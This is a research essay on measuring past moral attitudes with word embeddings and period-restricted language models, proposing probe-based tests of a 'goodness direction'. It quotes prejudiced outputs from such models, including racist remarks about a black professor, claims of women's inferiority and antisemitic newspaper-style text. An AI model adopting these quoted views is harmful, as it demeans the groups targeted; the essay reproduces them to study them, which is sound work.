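Some entries in the word lists are questionable. "Bear" counts as an animal, though in most books it is more often a verb, and "concerning" counts as a sign of concern, though it usually just means "about". "Neglect" is a bigger problem. A reformer who complains that the parish neglects its paupers uses "neglect" near "pauper", which lowers the score for concern even though the writer is showing concern.

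The rise was roughly steady across 160 years. A curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line, though it came close (*p* = 0.057), so the data show no clear jump that could be dated to before or after a reform. In the language itself, Leach and colleagues found that greater concern for a group predicted more positive words about it in later decades, but positive words did not predict later concern. They draw only tentative conclusions about what people believed, because the match between word vectors and surveyed beliefs over time is not strong.

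Word vectors seem to follow social facts more closely than beliefs. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* compared a century of American text with the US Census and found that changes in the vectors closely tracked changes in population and occupations. This suggests that language changes with society, but a census doesn't record what people thought was right.

### Who was using the word

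A word's vector depends on who uses the word, and the two sides of a moral dispute often choose different words. Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, compared "slave" and "servant", which could both refer to an enslaved person, in seven American newspapers from 1850 to 1865. In the four Southern papers, "servant" appeared with household words such as "apron", "linen" and "cook". In the Northern papers, which all opposed slavery, it was closer to religious words such as "Christ" and "faithful". Defenders of slavery also avoided naming it by writing of "our peculiar institution".

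This could change a score without anyone changing their mind. Suppose opponents and defenders each account for half the uses of "slavery" in one decade. The words around it average −0.8 in opponents' writing and 0.4 in defenders' writing, so its overall score is about −0.2. In the next decade, defenders use a euphemism half the time. Opponents now account for two thirds of the uses, and the score falls to −0.4. Park and Cordell's newspapers cover the years around the drop that Xie and colleagues found, so this might explain part of that drop.

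A modern case is easier to check because there are opinion polls. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) studied the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. The newspaper's descriptions of gay people became more humanising overall, but "homosexual" became much more strongly associated with dehumanising language than "gay" did. The newspaper began using "gay" in its own text in 1987, and by 2013 it limited "homosexual" mainly to quotations and clinical or sexual contexts. The share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal rose from 32 percent in 1986 to 73 percent in 2019. Someone who tracked only "homosexual" could have concluded that the newspaper was turning against gay people while the public became more accepting.

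Words that sound admirable can also be euphemisms. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman of *New York Times* articles about equality. The vectors for "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955 because "social equality" became less common as a euphemism in writing about racial segregation. The change could be mistaken for declining support for equality.

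### Why association is not judgment

A word's vector reflects which words appear near it, whatever the writer thinks of the person or thing it names. In Mendelsohn and colleagues' example, "A violently attacked B", B appears near unpleasant words even though the writer may well sympathize with B. The same would happen to "slave" in an abolitionist's account of a whipping.

Park and Cordell found that antislavery and proslavery newspapers both used mostly legal, political and economic words around "slave". Even the antislavery papers did not surround it with words likely to evoke sympathy. So the words near "slave" may barely distinguish the two kinds of newspaper.

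The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists "law" as a virtue word, under authority, and "war" as a vice word, under harm. Legal writing about slaves as property would therefore pull the curve for "slavery" towards virtue, and news of the Civil War would pull it towards vice, whether or not the writers approved of slavery.

The example words may have changed meaning too. Psychologists published the dictionary in 2009, and if one of its words meant something different in 1800, it would shift the average it is part of. The 89 percent accuracy over two centuries is somewhat reassuring, because it means most of the words still grouped as expected. But the virtue words could still group together around a different average, perhaps with more weight on obedience and less on fairness. A word could then move from vice to virtue because the meaning of virtue had changed, even if its own meaning had not.

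It is safest to treat these scores as a record of how people used certain words in print. They support the claim that writers of English books came to place slavery among bad things, but they are much weaker evidence of when most people came to think so.

### What later work has added

*Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) extended the record back to 1750, using 25,061 books from Project Gutenberg divided into fifty-year periods. It gave each word an emotional score by averaging the ratings of the twenty rated words nearest to it. Between consecutive periods, 7,885 words went from positive to negative and 8,787 went the other way. "Homeless", for example, fell from 0.11 in the late eighteenth century to −0.62 in the early nineteenth.

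Starting in 1750 helps in studying attitudes to slavery, but the first period runs to the end of the century, so it mixes books from before and after the British abolition campaign began. All the ratings also come from people alive now. If "obedient" sounds worse to them than it did to readers in 1760, every word that often appeared near it gets too low a score. Hegde and colleagues also trained language models on one period after another, and found that the models forgot earlier text and handled later changes in meaning poorly, which is a reason to train a separate model from scratch for each cutoff date.

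Vectors learned from a small collection can also move by chance. In *AETAS*, Wang (2025) used Old Bailey trial records from 1674 to 1913 to place words on a scale from mercy to retribution. To measure this noise, Wang split the text of each period in half and compared vectors learned from the two halves. If "justice" differs as much between two halves of one decade as between two decades, the difference between decades is not evidence of change. Researchers could run the same check on the 1860s drop for "slavery".

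*ChronoLens* (2026) replaces ordinary word vectors with sparse features from a language model, each active in only some texts. It covers 17.2 billion tokens of parliamentary text from 1803 to 2026. Its measure of change had a correlation of 0.72 with independent linguistic statistics, compared with 0.29 for ordinary vectors. It has no moral scale yet, but parliamentary records would suit one because they usually name the speaker, so a researcher could score a proposal's opponents and defenders separately.

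Many researchers now compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, as *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) describes. These vectors can distinguish "servant" in a sermon from "servant" in an advertisement for a sale. But the models that produce them have usually been trained on modern text, which brings back the problem of hindsight. *HALTT* warns that modern language models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. When Franzese and colleagues used one to look for words with both harmless and insulting senses, they gave it only the dictionary definitions, without the word itself.

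## What period-restricted models say about contested practices

Researchers can ask a period-restricted model such as talkie whether a wife should take a job and read its answer, without fitting a probe. Word vectors can't be questioned this way, though they can show that writers used "slavery" near words for vice. Yakura and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at questioning such models in September 2026, on twelve topics such as birth control and the death penalty.

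### Turning poll questions into open sentences

Yakura and colleagues began with about 420 wordings from old surveys, including questions that Gallup first asked between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 questions from the General Social Survey, choosing those on which opinion had changed most within each subject. After screening, 41 questions remained, and they chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

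The researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence without moral words. In 1969, Gallup asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. A model that has just read "wrong" may repeat it simply because it appeared in the question. The new version begins "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married" and stops after "is", so the model has to supply the judgment. The researchers also replaced terms that only people from one period would understand. A 1936 question about "the birth control movement" became a sentence about married couples limiting the number of their children.

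Small changes in wording could make talkie misread a sentence. It completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if the sentence were about childbirth, until Yakura and colleagues added "deliberately". When sentences about poor relief opened with the amount a government spends, talkie completed them with "large" instead of a verdict on the practice. The odd completions made these mistakes easy to spot. A probe would have given the pregnancy sentence an ordinary-looking score, so it would be sensible to have the model complete each test sentence before scoring it.

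Getting reasons from talkie was harder. When the sentence continued with "because", talkie restated its verdict as the reason. Telling it to avoid circular reasoning didn't help, because it repeated the wording of that instruction in its answers. Yakura and colleagues therefore asked for a one-word judgment first. They then gave talkie the sentence with that word filled in, followed by "The reason is that", and asked it to continue in at most twelve words.

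A program usually picks each next word at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same sentence can end in "good" on one run and "bad" on the next. Yakura and colleagues ran each item 25 times with this random sampling, and once more always taking the most probable word. They treated the majority verdict as the model's position. For euthanasia and spanking, the verdicts were mixed enough that they recorded talkie as divided.

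### Talkie, GPT-5.5 and the early polls

For comparison, Yakura and colleagues gave the same sentences to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 94 of 300 runs it commented on the question instead of giving a verdict, so they restricted it to two possible verdicts. GPT-5.5 then gave the opposite verdict from talkie on ten of the twelve topics.

These are three of the talkie completions that they used:

| Topic | Verdict | Reason |
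|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | Justifiable | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |
| Spanking a child who misbehaves | Justifiable | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
| Marriage between people of different races | Unsuccessful | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |

The answer "unsuccessful" for interracial marriage is ambiguous. It is a prediction about how such marriages turn out, and someone could make it without thinking the marriages wrong. Yakura and colleagues had rejected poll questions that called for predictions, but talkie's answer to a moral question could still be one. Many writers of the time argued against interracial marriage by forecasting misery for the couple, so the answer probably reflects the text talkie was trained on. It is still weaker evidence of moral condemnation than "wicked" would have been.

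The difference from GPT-5.5 shows that talkie's answers aren't modern, but they may still not match public opinion in 1930. To check whether they do, Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest poll on each of the eight Gallup topics. The verdict was on the majority's side for five of the eight, or five of seven without abortion, where the poll question doesn't match. This is a weak match, since tossing a coin for each topic would get at least five of eight right about 36 percent of the time.

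Talkie may have done better than this suggests, because the polls came later and sampled the general public instead of people who wrote books. One of its verdicts could differ from a 1950s poll and still match most of what was in print in 1930. The result on GPT-5.5 may also look stronger than it is, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics. They warn against treating ten out of twelve as an estimate for moral topics in general.

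An experiment with 240 people used these verdicts as material. After talking with talkie, participants no longer rated people of 100 years ago, on average, as valuing kindness and honesty more than people do today. Participants who talked with GPT-5.5 hardly changed their ratings.

### Four conditions for trusting the answers

Yakura and colleagues list four conditions that a study of this kind must meet, and their own study meets some better than others.

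The training text has to support any claims researchers make about the period. They should say what the text contains and compare the model's positions with outside evidence from the time, as Yakura and colleagues tried to do with the polls.

The cutoff has to hold for the whole system that produces the answers, including its prompts, chat training and any safety filter. The study is unclear about which version of talkie it used, describing the same system in one place as having no instruction tuning and in another as instruction-tuned. The difference matters because Levine and colleagues used feedback from a modern model to train the chat version, which may have moved the chat version's verdicts towards present-day views.

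Researchers also have to report how they obtained the answers, since their choice of prompts and examples can create the contrast they present as a finding. The table above quotes talkie word for word, but Yakura and colleagues selected each completion from the 25 runs, partly because it was clear to a modern reader and possible to guess. The majority verdicts are therefore better evidence than the reasons, which show what kind of argument talkie can produce but not how often it does so.

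Finally, GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, ability, style and post-training as well as in the date of its training text, so some of the ten disagreements may come from how OpenAI trained it to answer moral questions. Yakura and colleagues say that no available model differs from a period-restricted one only in its cutoff, and they recommend repeating the study with talkie's modern twin, which is a much closer match.

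### Prejudice in ordinary output

Most other reports of moral output come from people trying out a chatbot. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, because "the association would be injurious to him", and that black professors should teach only black pupils. They also quote it describing women as intellectually inferior to men.

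Polay and colleagues, historians and computer scientists who work with archives, object to presenting such answers as the voice of 1930. They argue that a casual user could think everyone then believed the remark about women, when it was largely the view of a white elite. They probably understate how common the belief was, but their complaint about the sources is fair. Talkie was trained only on print, so its training data has no letters, diaries or other handwritten records, and nobody outside the project can check which books were included.

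The historians would also like talkie to have guardrails, further training to stop a model from producing offensive answers. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that talkie's makers chose not to clean up its views. They later added only a filter that hides flagged messages until the user clicks to see them. The historians may well be right about a public chatbot, but guardrails would be a serious problem for a test of moral directions because they would train present-day disapproval into the model.

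A single answer about a black professor doesn't show how often talkie writes such things, and the question raises the subject of race. *Wieszcz-XIX*, the paper on Polish models with a 1918 cutoff, shows how much the prompt matters. Given a stock phrase of the time, "The Jewish question in Galicia", both of the larger models continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The one with 107 million parameters wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The one with 349 million imitated a statistical article and gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews in a province, but put the total there at 82,000 three lines away.

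Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. Among 2,577 continuations of prompts that named no group, 320 (about 12 percent) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Of these, 32 were read by hand and three were judged prejudiced. If that share held for the rest, a little over 1 percent of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

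In the paper, five modern language models also judged the continuations that an earlier version of its search had flagged. The harshest judge found more than six times as much prejudice as the most lenient. So present-day judges may disagree about what moral attitude an old-fashioned sentence expresses, even when they can read the model's words.

Göttlich and colleagues claim more broadly that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than a modern model with a prompt. Their article gives no sample answers or figures in support, so for now the claim adds little to the evidence from talkie.

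### Whose answer it is

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools for behavioral science* (2024), Varnum, Baumard, Atari and Gray proposed a more ambitious use of such models. They suggested giving psychology questionnaires to a model trained on the writing of people who have died, and treating its answers as an approximation of theirs. If this worked, a researcher could estimate what people in 1780 thought about slavery.

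Yakura and colleagues reject the strong version of this idea, that such a model can be treated as a person sampled from the population of the time. They also had a practical reason for caution, because talkie does not stay coherent in long conversations.

The year a given answer reflects is also unclear. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. One reply gave James Buchanan as the president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor, which fits only the winter of 1860–61. Breen also asked talkie 70 times about its age, job and home. The replies mostly described men, often in London, with jobs such as physician or journalist.

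Breen attributes some of this to post-training on books such as an 1859 guide to etiquette, and thinks the chat version reflects late Victorian polite society more than the base model does. The style of the prompt also affects the output. A modern-sounding request for a poem produced one closer in style to the 1920s, while a request in an eighteenth-century tone produced an older rhyme scheme.

For a reversed case, this could make the period's view look more widely shared than it was. An answer from the chat version that a married woman should stay at home may reflect opinion in 1860, when fewer writers disagreed, rather than in 1930. A probe could have the same problem, because test sentences in Victorian prose might produce activations that reflect mainly Victorian books. A researcher could check for this by writing each test sentence in the style of several decades.

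### Modern models retrained on old books

Before large period-restricted models existed, researchers approximated them by training modern models further on old text. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 such models from Meta's Llama 3, one small and one large for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to study how moral views change over time, so that AI systems would not entrench today's views.

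The comparison of the models started with 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and sets of dilemmas, which were expanded to 5,104 by varying the wording and adding scenarios. Each model's answers were then averaged into 19 numbers. Some measure which moral rule the answers favour when two rules conflict, and others measure how much weight the answers give to certain considerations or which general outlook on the world they lean towards. Such a profile could show that the seventeenth-century model gives more weight to authority than the twentieth-century one, but it is too general to show whether a model's answers support or oppose slavery.

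Qiu and colleagues then use the models as stand-ins for people of each century. One of their tests gives an AI system the preferences of successive centuries and rewards it for coming close to the values of later ones. Both this test and the goodness test depend on the assumption that later values are progress.

These models almost certainly kept modern values from Llama 3, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, mostly recent. The old text for all nine centuries is 38 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much. The seventeenth-century model may well sound convincing, but as with other fine-tuned models, the extra training does not remove what Llama 3 had learned about abolition. Qiu and colleagues also used modern examples to teach the models to answer questions. GPT-4 had selected these examples as timeless and free of moral preferences.

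Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) did something similar with recent decades in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, a set they call BookPAGE, and fine-tuned three modern chat models separately on each decade. They had each model finish sentences that don't mention gender, race or religion, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They took 50 answers to each prompt and had GPT-4 sort them by the kind of person described.

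The share of answers that put women in leading roles rose from 8 percent for the 1950s to 22 percent for the 2010s. References to same-sex relationships rose from none for the 1980s to 10 percent for the 2000s. Negative portrayals of Islam also rose, from 26 to 38 percent in the 2000s, so not every change was towards tolerance.

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that these patterns come mainly from the novels and not from the original models. This is a reasonable conclusion for the changes between decades, because every decade's version starts from the same model, so any differences between them should come from the novels. In a separate check, they counted how many of the names in Llama's answers about the 1950s also appear in novels of that decade. The share rose from 0.4 percent before fine-tuning to 23 percent after.

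However, the goodness test depends on a score's level as well as how it changes. Suppose Llama's original training adds five percentage points to every decade's figure for women leaders. The novels alone would then have produced 3 and 17 percent instead of 8 and 22. The rise is 14 points either way, so the trend would be correct even though each decade's figure was wrong. Similarly, fine-tuned models could show slavery scoring steadily worse from one century to the next even if disapproval of slavery in the original model's modern training data had pushed the earliest score from acceptable to bad.

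BookPAGE also measures who appears in which role, not what the writer approves of. A novelist may give a company a male CEO to criticise that arrangement.

### Why an answer cannot replace the probe

When talkie completes a sentence about interracial marriage, it produces words that a writer before 1931 would likely have used. It would do this if its goodness direction represented approval, but it could also do this if the direction represented harm and other parts of the model supplied the opinion such a writer would express.

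Training on old novels gives a model some incentive to distinguish what a speaker approves of from what is harmful, because the novels are full of cruel people who defend what they do. A model needs the language of self-justification to predict a cruel guardian's speech, and information about the harm to predict the narrator's next paragraph, in which the child is hungry and afraid. A model that tracked only what the current speaker approves of would predict the narrator's paragraph poorly.

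Present-day models' stated verdicts are an uncertain guide to what the models have learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) looks for the set of moral labels in which a model can best predict each label from the others. On two collections of moral judgments, this method did better than direct questioning of both base models and chatbots. The base models therefore contained more information about morality than was evident from their answers. Applied to talkie, though, the method might only bring out the period's consensus, which could be as consistent as the later view.

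Models' answers also change for reasons unrelated to the act being judged. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) added irrelevant emotional pictures and stories to moral questions, which shifted the models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in clear-cut cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings that models' abstract answers follow one principle and their judgments of concrete cases another, and that their moral arguments change to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Yakura and colleagues' participants noticed something similar in talkie, whose answers supported equality in general but denied it to particular groups.

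The parts of a model that produce a moral verdict may not be specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) studied how 14 modern models complete phrases similar to Yakura and colleagues' open sentences, such as one about stealing medicine for a dying child. It identified which attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, change the answer. It then tested those heads on 227 pairs of phrases, some about morality and others about prudence, etiquette, beauty or evidence. When the phrases included the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral and non-moral judgments (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90.

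So a model may use largely the same internal computation to call an act wicked as to call it unwise or rude. This is consistent with talkie's use of "unsuccessful", and it suggests that a goodness direction fitted to such verdicts could represent any kind of unfavourable judgment. Fitting the direction to descriptions of acts that contain no verdict reduces this risk.

Stated verdicts are still useful for choosing what to probe. If most runs of talkie's base model produced approval of interracial marriage, its training text might contain more dissent than expected, or later text might have leaked in, and the topic would be a poor reversed case. If nearly every run produced condemnation, the period's view would clearly be in the model, and the probe's score would be informative. A low score would agree with the verdict and could simply reflect the same disapproval. A score close to that of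 an ordinary wedding would mean that the direction contains something other than the model's stated opinion.

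## How to run the full test

Nobody appears to have published a study that fits a goodness direction in a period-restricted model and compares the direction's scores with later moral views. Yakura and colleagues came closest, but they studied what talkie wrote, not its activations. Researchers have tried most of the necessary methods separately on modern models, and a full test could combine them.

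The test fits a probe on cases where two explanations agree and applies it to cases where they differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, applied this method to truth. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given the name Bob accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They fitted probes only on easy questions with the name Alice, where the model's answer was the correct one. Then they tested the probes on hard questions with the name Bob, where the two answers differed. The best kind of probe averaged 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the performance of a probe fitted to Bob's errors and 1 is that of a probe fitted to correct answers.

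This is encouraging, because the probes could have detected what the model was about to output instead. But these models had learned the correct answers before light fine-tuning taught them Bob's errors. A model trained on eighteenth-century books had no earlier training in the later view of slavery.

### Fitting the direction to uncontested acts

The researcher needs a few hundred contrast pairs about acts that people of the period judged as we do today, such as returning or keeping a lost purse. None of the pairs should mention race, sex, rank or servitude. If most of the thieves were servants and most of the benefactors were gentlemen, the direction could partly measure rank, and it would then give a low score to any sentence with a bondman in it. Pairs about obedience should also be left out, because treating an obedient servant as good and a defiant one as bad would build the period's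 view of servitude into the direction.

Researchers now often have a modern model write such pairs. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, for example, selected its 240 pairs from 1,200 candidates written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model-written pairs would suit the modern twin better than talkie, since Underwood and colleagues found that a modern model did not match the style of period prose even when shown examples. Adapting sentences from old books is safer. With TypewriterLM, a researcher can also search the training text and reject any sentence that appears there word for word, because the model may have memorised the text that follows it.

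The sentences should come from several decades. Underwood and colleagues point out that a 1930 cutoff does not guarantee that talkie can tell earlier decades apart. They also think its training text probably leans towards later decades, when publishers brought out more books. Breen's chat with talkie pointed to about 1860 instead, so we shouldn't assume that talkie's scores reflect any particular decade.

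People who don't know the purpose of the study should check the pairs. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* had five annotators rate 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to, and kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended answer and category. A historical test needs two such panels, one of ordinary people giving present-day judgments and one of historians judging from printed sources what most writers of the period would have said. The fitting set should include only pairs on which both panels agree.

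The researcher also has to choose a layer, and could easily pick one that gives the hoped-for answer about slavery. Mallen and colleagues used a rule that prevents this, and the researcher can apply it using only uncontested acts. It picks the earliest layer whose performance above chance is at least 95 percent of the best layer's. For example, if the best layer ranks a good text above a bad one 90 percent of the time, it is 40 points above chance. The rule then picks the first layer that ranks them correctly at least 88 percent of the time (38 points above chance).

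Refitting the probe shows whether the direction is stable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* drew 200 random samples from its training pairs, with some pairs repeated and others missing, and fitted a new direction to each. It counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the refitted directions was above 0.8. It is also useful to compare the direction with random ones, because Mallen and colleagues found that some random directions separate true from false reasonably well by luck.

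Finally, the researcher should write down the plan before scoring any reversed case, including what each possible result would mean. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* did this. It also found that parts of a model look more specialised for morality when researchers test them on the same examples used to find them.

### Scoring a reversed case

An obvious pair for slavery is "He kept his bondman" and "He freed his bondman". Both sentences mention a bondman, so subtracting one score from the other should remove most of the effect of the word itself.

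But a higher score for freeing him is not enough to show that the direction represents the later view. People who accepted slavery could regard freeing a slave as generous, and some slaveholders freed slaves in their wills. A direction that represents approval would also score freeing him above keeping him. The test depends on whether keeping him scores more like an ordinary failure to be generous or more like a crime.

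Two uncontested pairs can serve as benchmarks. A master who holds an apprentice to the end of his agreed term does nothing wrong, though releasing him early might be kind. Someone who keeps a kidnapped traveller locked up does something that both periods condemn. These scores are invented:

| Pair | Keeps him | Lets him go | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apprentice with a year left to serve | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
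| A bondman | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A kidnapped traveller | −1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The researcher can then work out how far the bondman's difference lies along the way from the apprentice's to the traveller's:

*L* = (*g* − *g*₀) ÷ (*g*₁ − *g*₀)

Here *g* is the difference for the contested pair, *g*₀ is the difference for the pair that resembles the period consensus, and *g*₁ is the difference for the pair that resembles the later view. An *L* of 0 matches the period consensus and an *L* of 1 matches the later view. In the invented example, *L* is (1.0 − 0.6) ÷ (2.4 − 0.6), or 0.22, so the model treats keeping a bondman more like keeping an apprentice.

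The same formula works for practices that people once condemned and now accept. For a married woman who takes a paid post, *g*₀ could come from a mother who leaves a sick child to go dancing, and *g*₁ from an unmarried woman who takes a post as a governess. *L* is still 0 for the period's view and 1 for the later view.

The weakness of this method is that *L* depends on the benchmarks. If the researcher replaced the kidnapped traveller with a guest who is kept talking too long, *g*₁ would shrink and *L* would rise. Choosing several benchmarks of each kind in advance and having the two panels check them would limit this problem. Each practice also needs perhaps twenty wordings, all in equally flat language. The wordings for slavery should specify who is being held.

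### An approval direction

The researcher should also fit an approval direction, based on what people in the text are said to praise or condemn. It requires sentences in which the act and the reaction vary independently:

| Act | Reaction |
|---|---|
| He sheltered the lost stranger | and the whole parish praised him |
| He sheltered the lost stranger | and the whole parish condemned him |
| He robbed the lost stranger | and the whole parish praised him |
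| He robbed the lost stranger | and the whole parish condemned him |

The approval direction is the average activation for the praised men minus the average for the condemned men. Each group contains one shelterer and one robber, so the effect of the act mostly cancels out. The reaction should come first in half of the sentences, because the activation at the end of a sentence may mainly reflect whatever came last.

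Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a similar design to study truth. They had modern models play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. Some test statements were false but believable at the time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and others were false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Playing a character lowered the truth probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected, so the probe responded partly to what the character would endorse.

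The effect was limited, however. After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 to answer in character, the falsehoods the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 is a typical truth. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The fine-tuning itself raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05.

The goodness test can use the approval direction in a similar way. If a crew cheers its captain for throwing a sick man overboard, the scene should score high along the approval direction and low along the goodness direction. If it scores high along both, the supposed goodness direction is measuring praise. The researcher should also score the reversed cases, with no reaction mentioned, along both directions. If keeping a bondman had an *L* of 0.1 along the approval direction and 0.8 along the goodness direction, the model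 would have separate information about what people praised and about something closer to the later view.

Even if the cheering crew gets a low goodness score, the direction could still track the author's approval rather than the crew's, because authors often describe cruel crowds to condemn them. The reversed cases are still necessary because authors in the training text need not condemn slavery in this way.

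### Controls

Some control sentences should involve bondmen but no moral reversal. For example, writers of both periods would condemn a master who lets a sick bondman starve and think better of one who nurses him. If the direction fails to separate these two, the model may be unable to handle sentences about bondmen, and its score for slavery would mean little.

The test should also include both practices that were accepted then and are condemned now, such as slavery, and practices that were condemned then and are accepted now, such as women voting. Writers often argue angrily about disputed practices, so a direction that responded to anger would give all of them low scores. It would appear to match the later view on slavery and the period's view on women voting. A direction that responded to rarity would be harder to detect, because it would score slavery as normal and a woman voting as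 bad, matching the period consensus in both cases. Including harmless but unusual acts, such as keeping a tame otter, would reveal the problem, because this direction would score them as bad too.

If the direction tracks approval, scores for forced sterilisation should rise and then fall across successive cutoffs. If books simply became gentler in tone over the decades, the scores would steadily rise or steadily fall. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models, each with 110 million parameters, trained on old newspapers with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, a period that covers both the growth and the decline of the eugenics movement. The models are versions of BERT, the type of model in which Schramowski and colleagues found their MoralDirection, but they may be too small to handle complicated sentences.

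A sentiment direction would help separate wrongdoing from misfortune. The researcher can fit it to events that are nobody's fault, such as a child dying of fever or recovering from it, and then remove the goodness direction's component along the sentiment direction. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* gives a reason to expect some overlap between the two. It tested 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person. When the prompt left out the word "morally", the attention heads behind moral verdicts accounted for as much of the effect on these pairs as on judgments of conduct.

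Removing sentiment could also remove too much. Part of what makes slavery wrong is the suffering it causes, so a direction that represents harm would overlap with one that represents misfortune. It would be best to report *L* both with and without the adjustment.

The researcher uses the modern twin to check whether the sentences work. The twin's model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, lists 260 billion tokens of training text, the same as talkie's. The twin learned from the present-day web, so its *L* should be close to 1 for every reversed case. If its *L* is 0.3 for interracial marriage, the wording or the benchmarks are probably at fault, and the researcher should drop the case before looking at talkie's score.

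Checking whether the model uses the direction is also worthwhile. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* removed the ten attention heads it had identified in each model, which reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a standard collection by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. If the model uses the goodness direction, removing it should likewise have a much larger effect than removing random directions.

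### Leakage and dissent in the training text

A score that matches the later view could come from leaked modern text or from people of the period who already disagreed with the consensus. The usual leakage tests, which measure how much probability the model assigns to later events and whether it can recall them, would miss most leaked moral opinion.

If the training text is public, the researcher can search it for each practice and read what comes up. They can also measure how much a leak would matter by training two small models, one on the clean text and one on the same text plus a known number of later documents about slavery. If one later document in every 10,000 barely changes *L*, a few missed prefaces cannot explain a large effect.

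To measure the influence of dissent, the researcher removes dissenting passages from the training text and trains the model again. Software can find every passage that mentions slavery, and a modern model can label the ones that object to it. The modern model only labels passages, so none of its own writing enters the training text. The researcher should also train a comparison model on the original text minus an equal amount of writing about slavery that doesn't object to it, since removing any text on a subject may weaken what the model learns about it.

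An antislavery pamphlet also describes whippings and separated families, so deleting it removes information about harm as well as an opinion. If *L* then falls, either loss could be the cause. It could help distinguish them to train a third model on text that keeps the descriptions and omits only the sentences that argue or condemn.

The method works only when dissent is a small part of the record. Yakura and colleagues suggest a related experiment that shows this limit, in which two copies of a 1930 model continue training on text up to 1950, one of them on text without the Second World War. They say someone would have to construct the text without the war, because nearly all writing from the period refers to it and filtering would leave almost nothing. Removing objections to slavery from text before 1780 is a much smaller job, but removing the argument over women's suffrage from text up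 to 1913 might be close to impossible.

How a collection dates its documents affects what there is to remove. Qiu and colleagues date their training texts by year of creation, so a letter written to Thomas Jefferson in 1804 counts as a text from 1804. A collection that follows this rule and has a 1780 cutoff could include the Germantown protest, which a rule based on printing dates would exclude.

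Retraining takes less compute if the versions share most of their training. For models with different cutoffs, Evans suggested training one model up to the earlier date, then making two copies and continuing only one of them with later text. For the dissent experiment, the shared training would use all the text that never mentions slavery. One copy would then train on all the writing about slavery, and the other on the same writing without the objections. Evans thought that models trained this way might be slightly worse because of the change in material. In this experiment, both copies would also train on the text about slavery last, which could give it more influence than usual.

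### Adding facts and testimony to the prompt

Defences of slavery rested partly on false claims about enslaved people and on ignorance of how they lived. A direction that represents harm could therefore score slavery as acceptable because the model lacks the relevant facts. The researcher can add these facts to the prompt, just before the test sentence, and see whether *L* changes.

One passage could be a plain account of a slave-ship voyage by a survivor such as Equiano, with every word of condemnation removed. Another could say that all respectable people now abhor slavery, without describing it. The account should move *L* if the direction represents harm, while the report of changed opinion should move it if the direction represents approval. As controls, other prompts should contain either a dull passage of the same length or a sad one about something else. The sad passage is needed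 because Zhang found that irrelevant emotional stories can shift models' moral judgments.

Models can use some new information in a prompt. Levine and colleagues showed their pre-1931 models a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and the models then wrote a few correct programs, each either a single line or a small change to an example. TypewriterLM can read 8,192 tokens at a time, enough for several pages of testimony.

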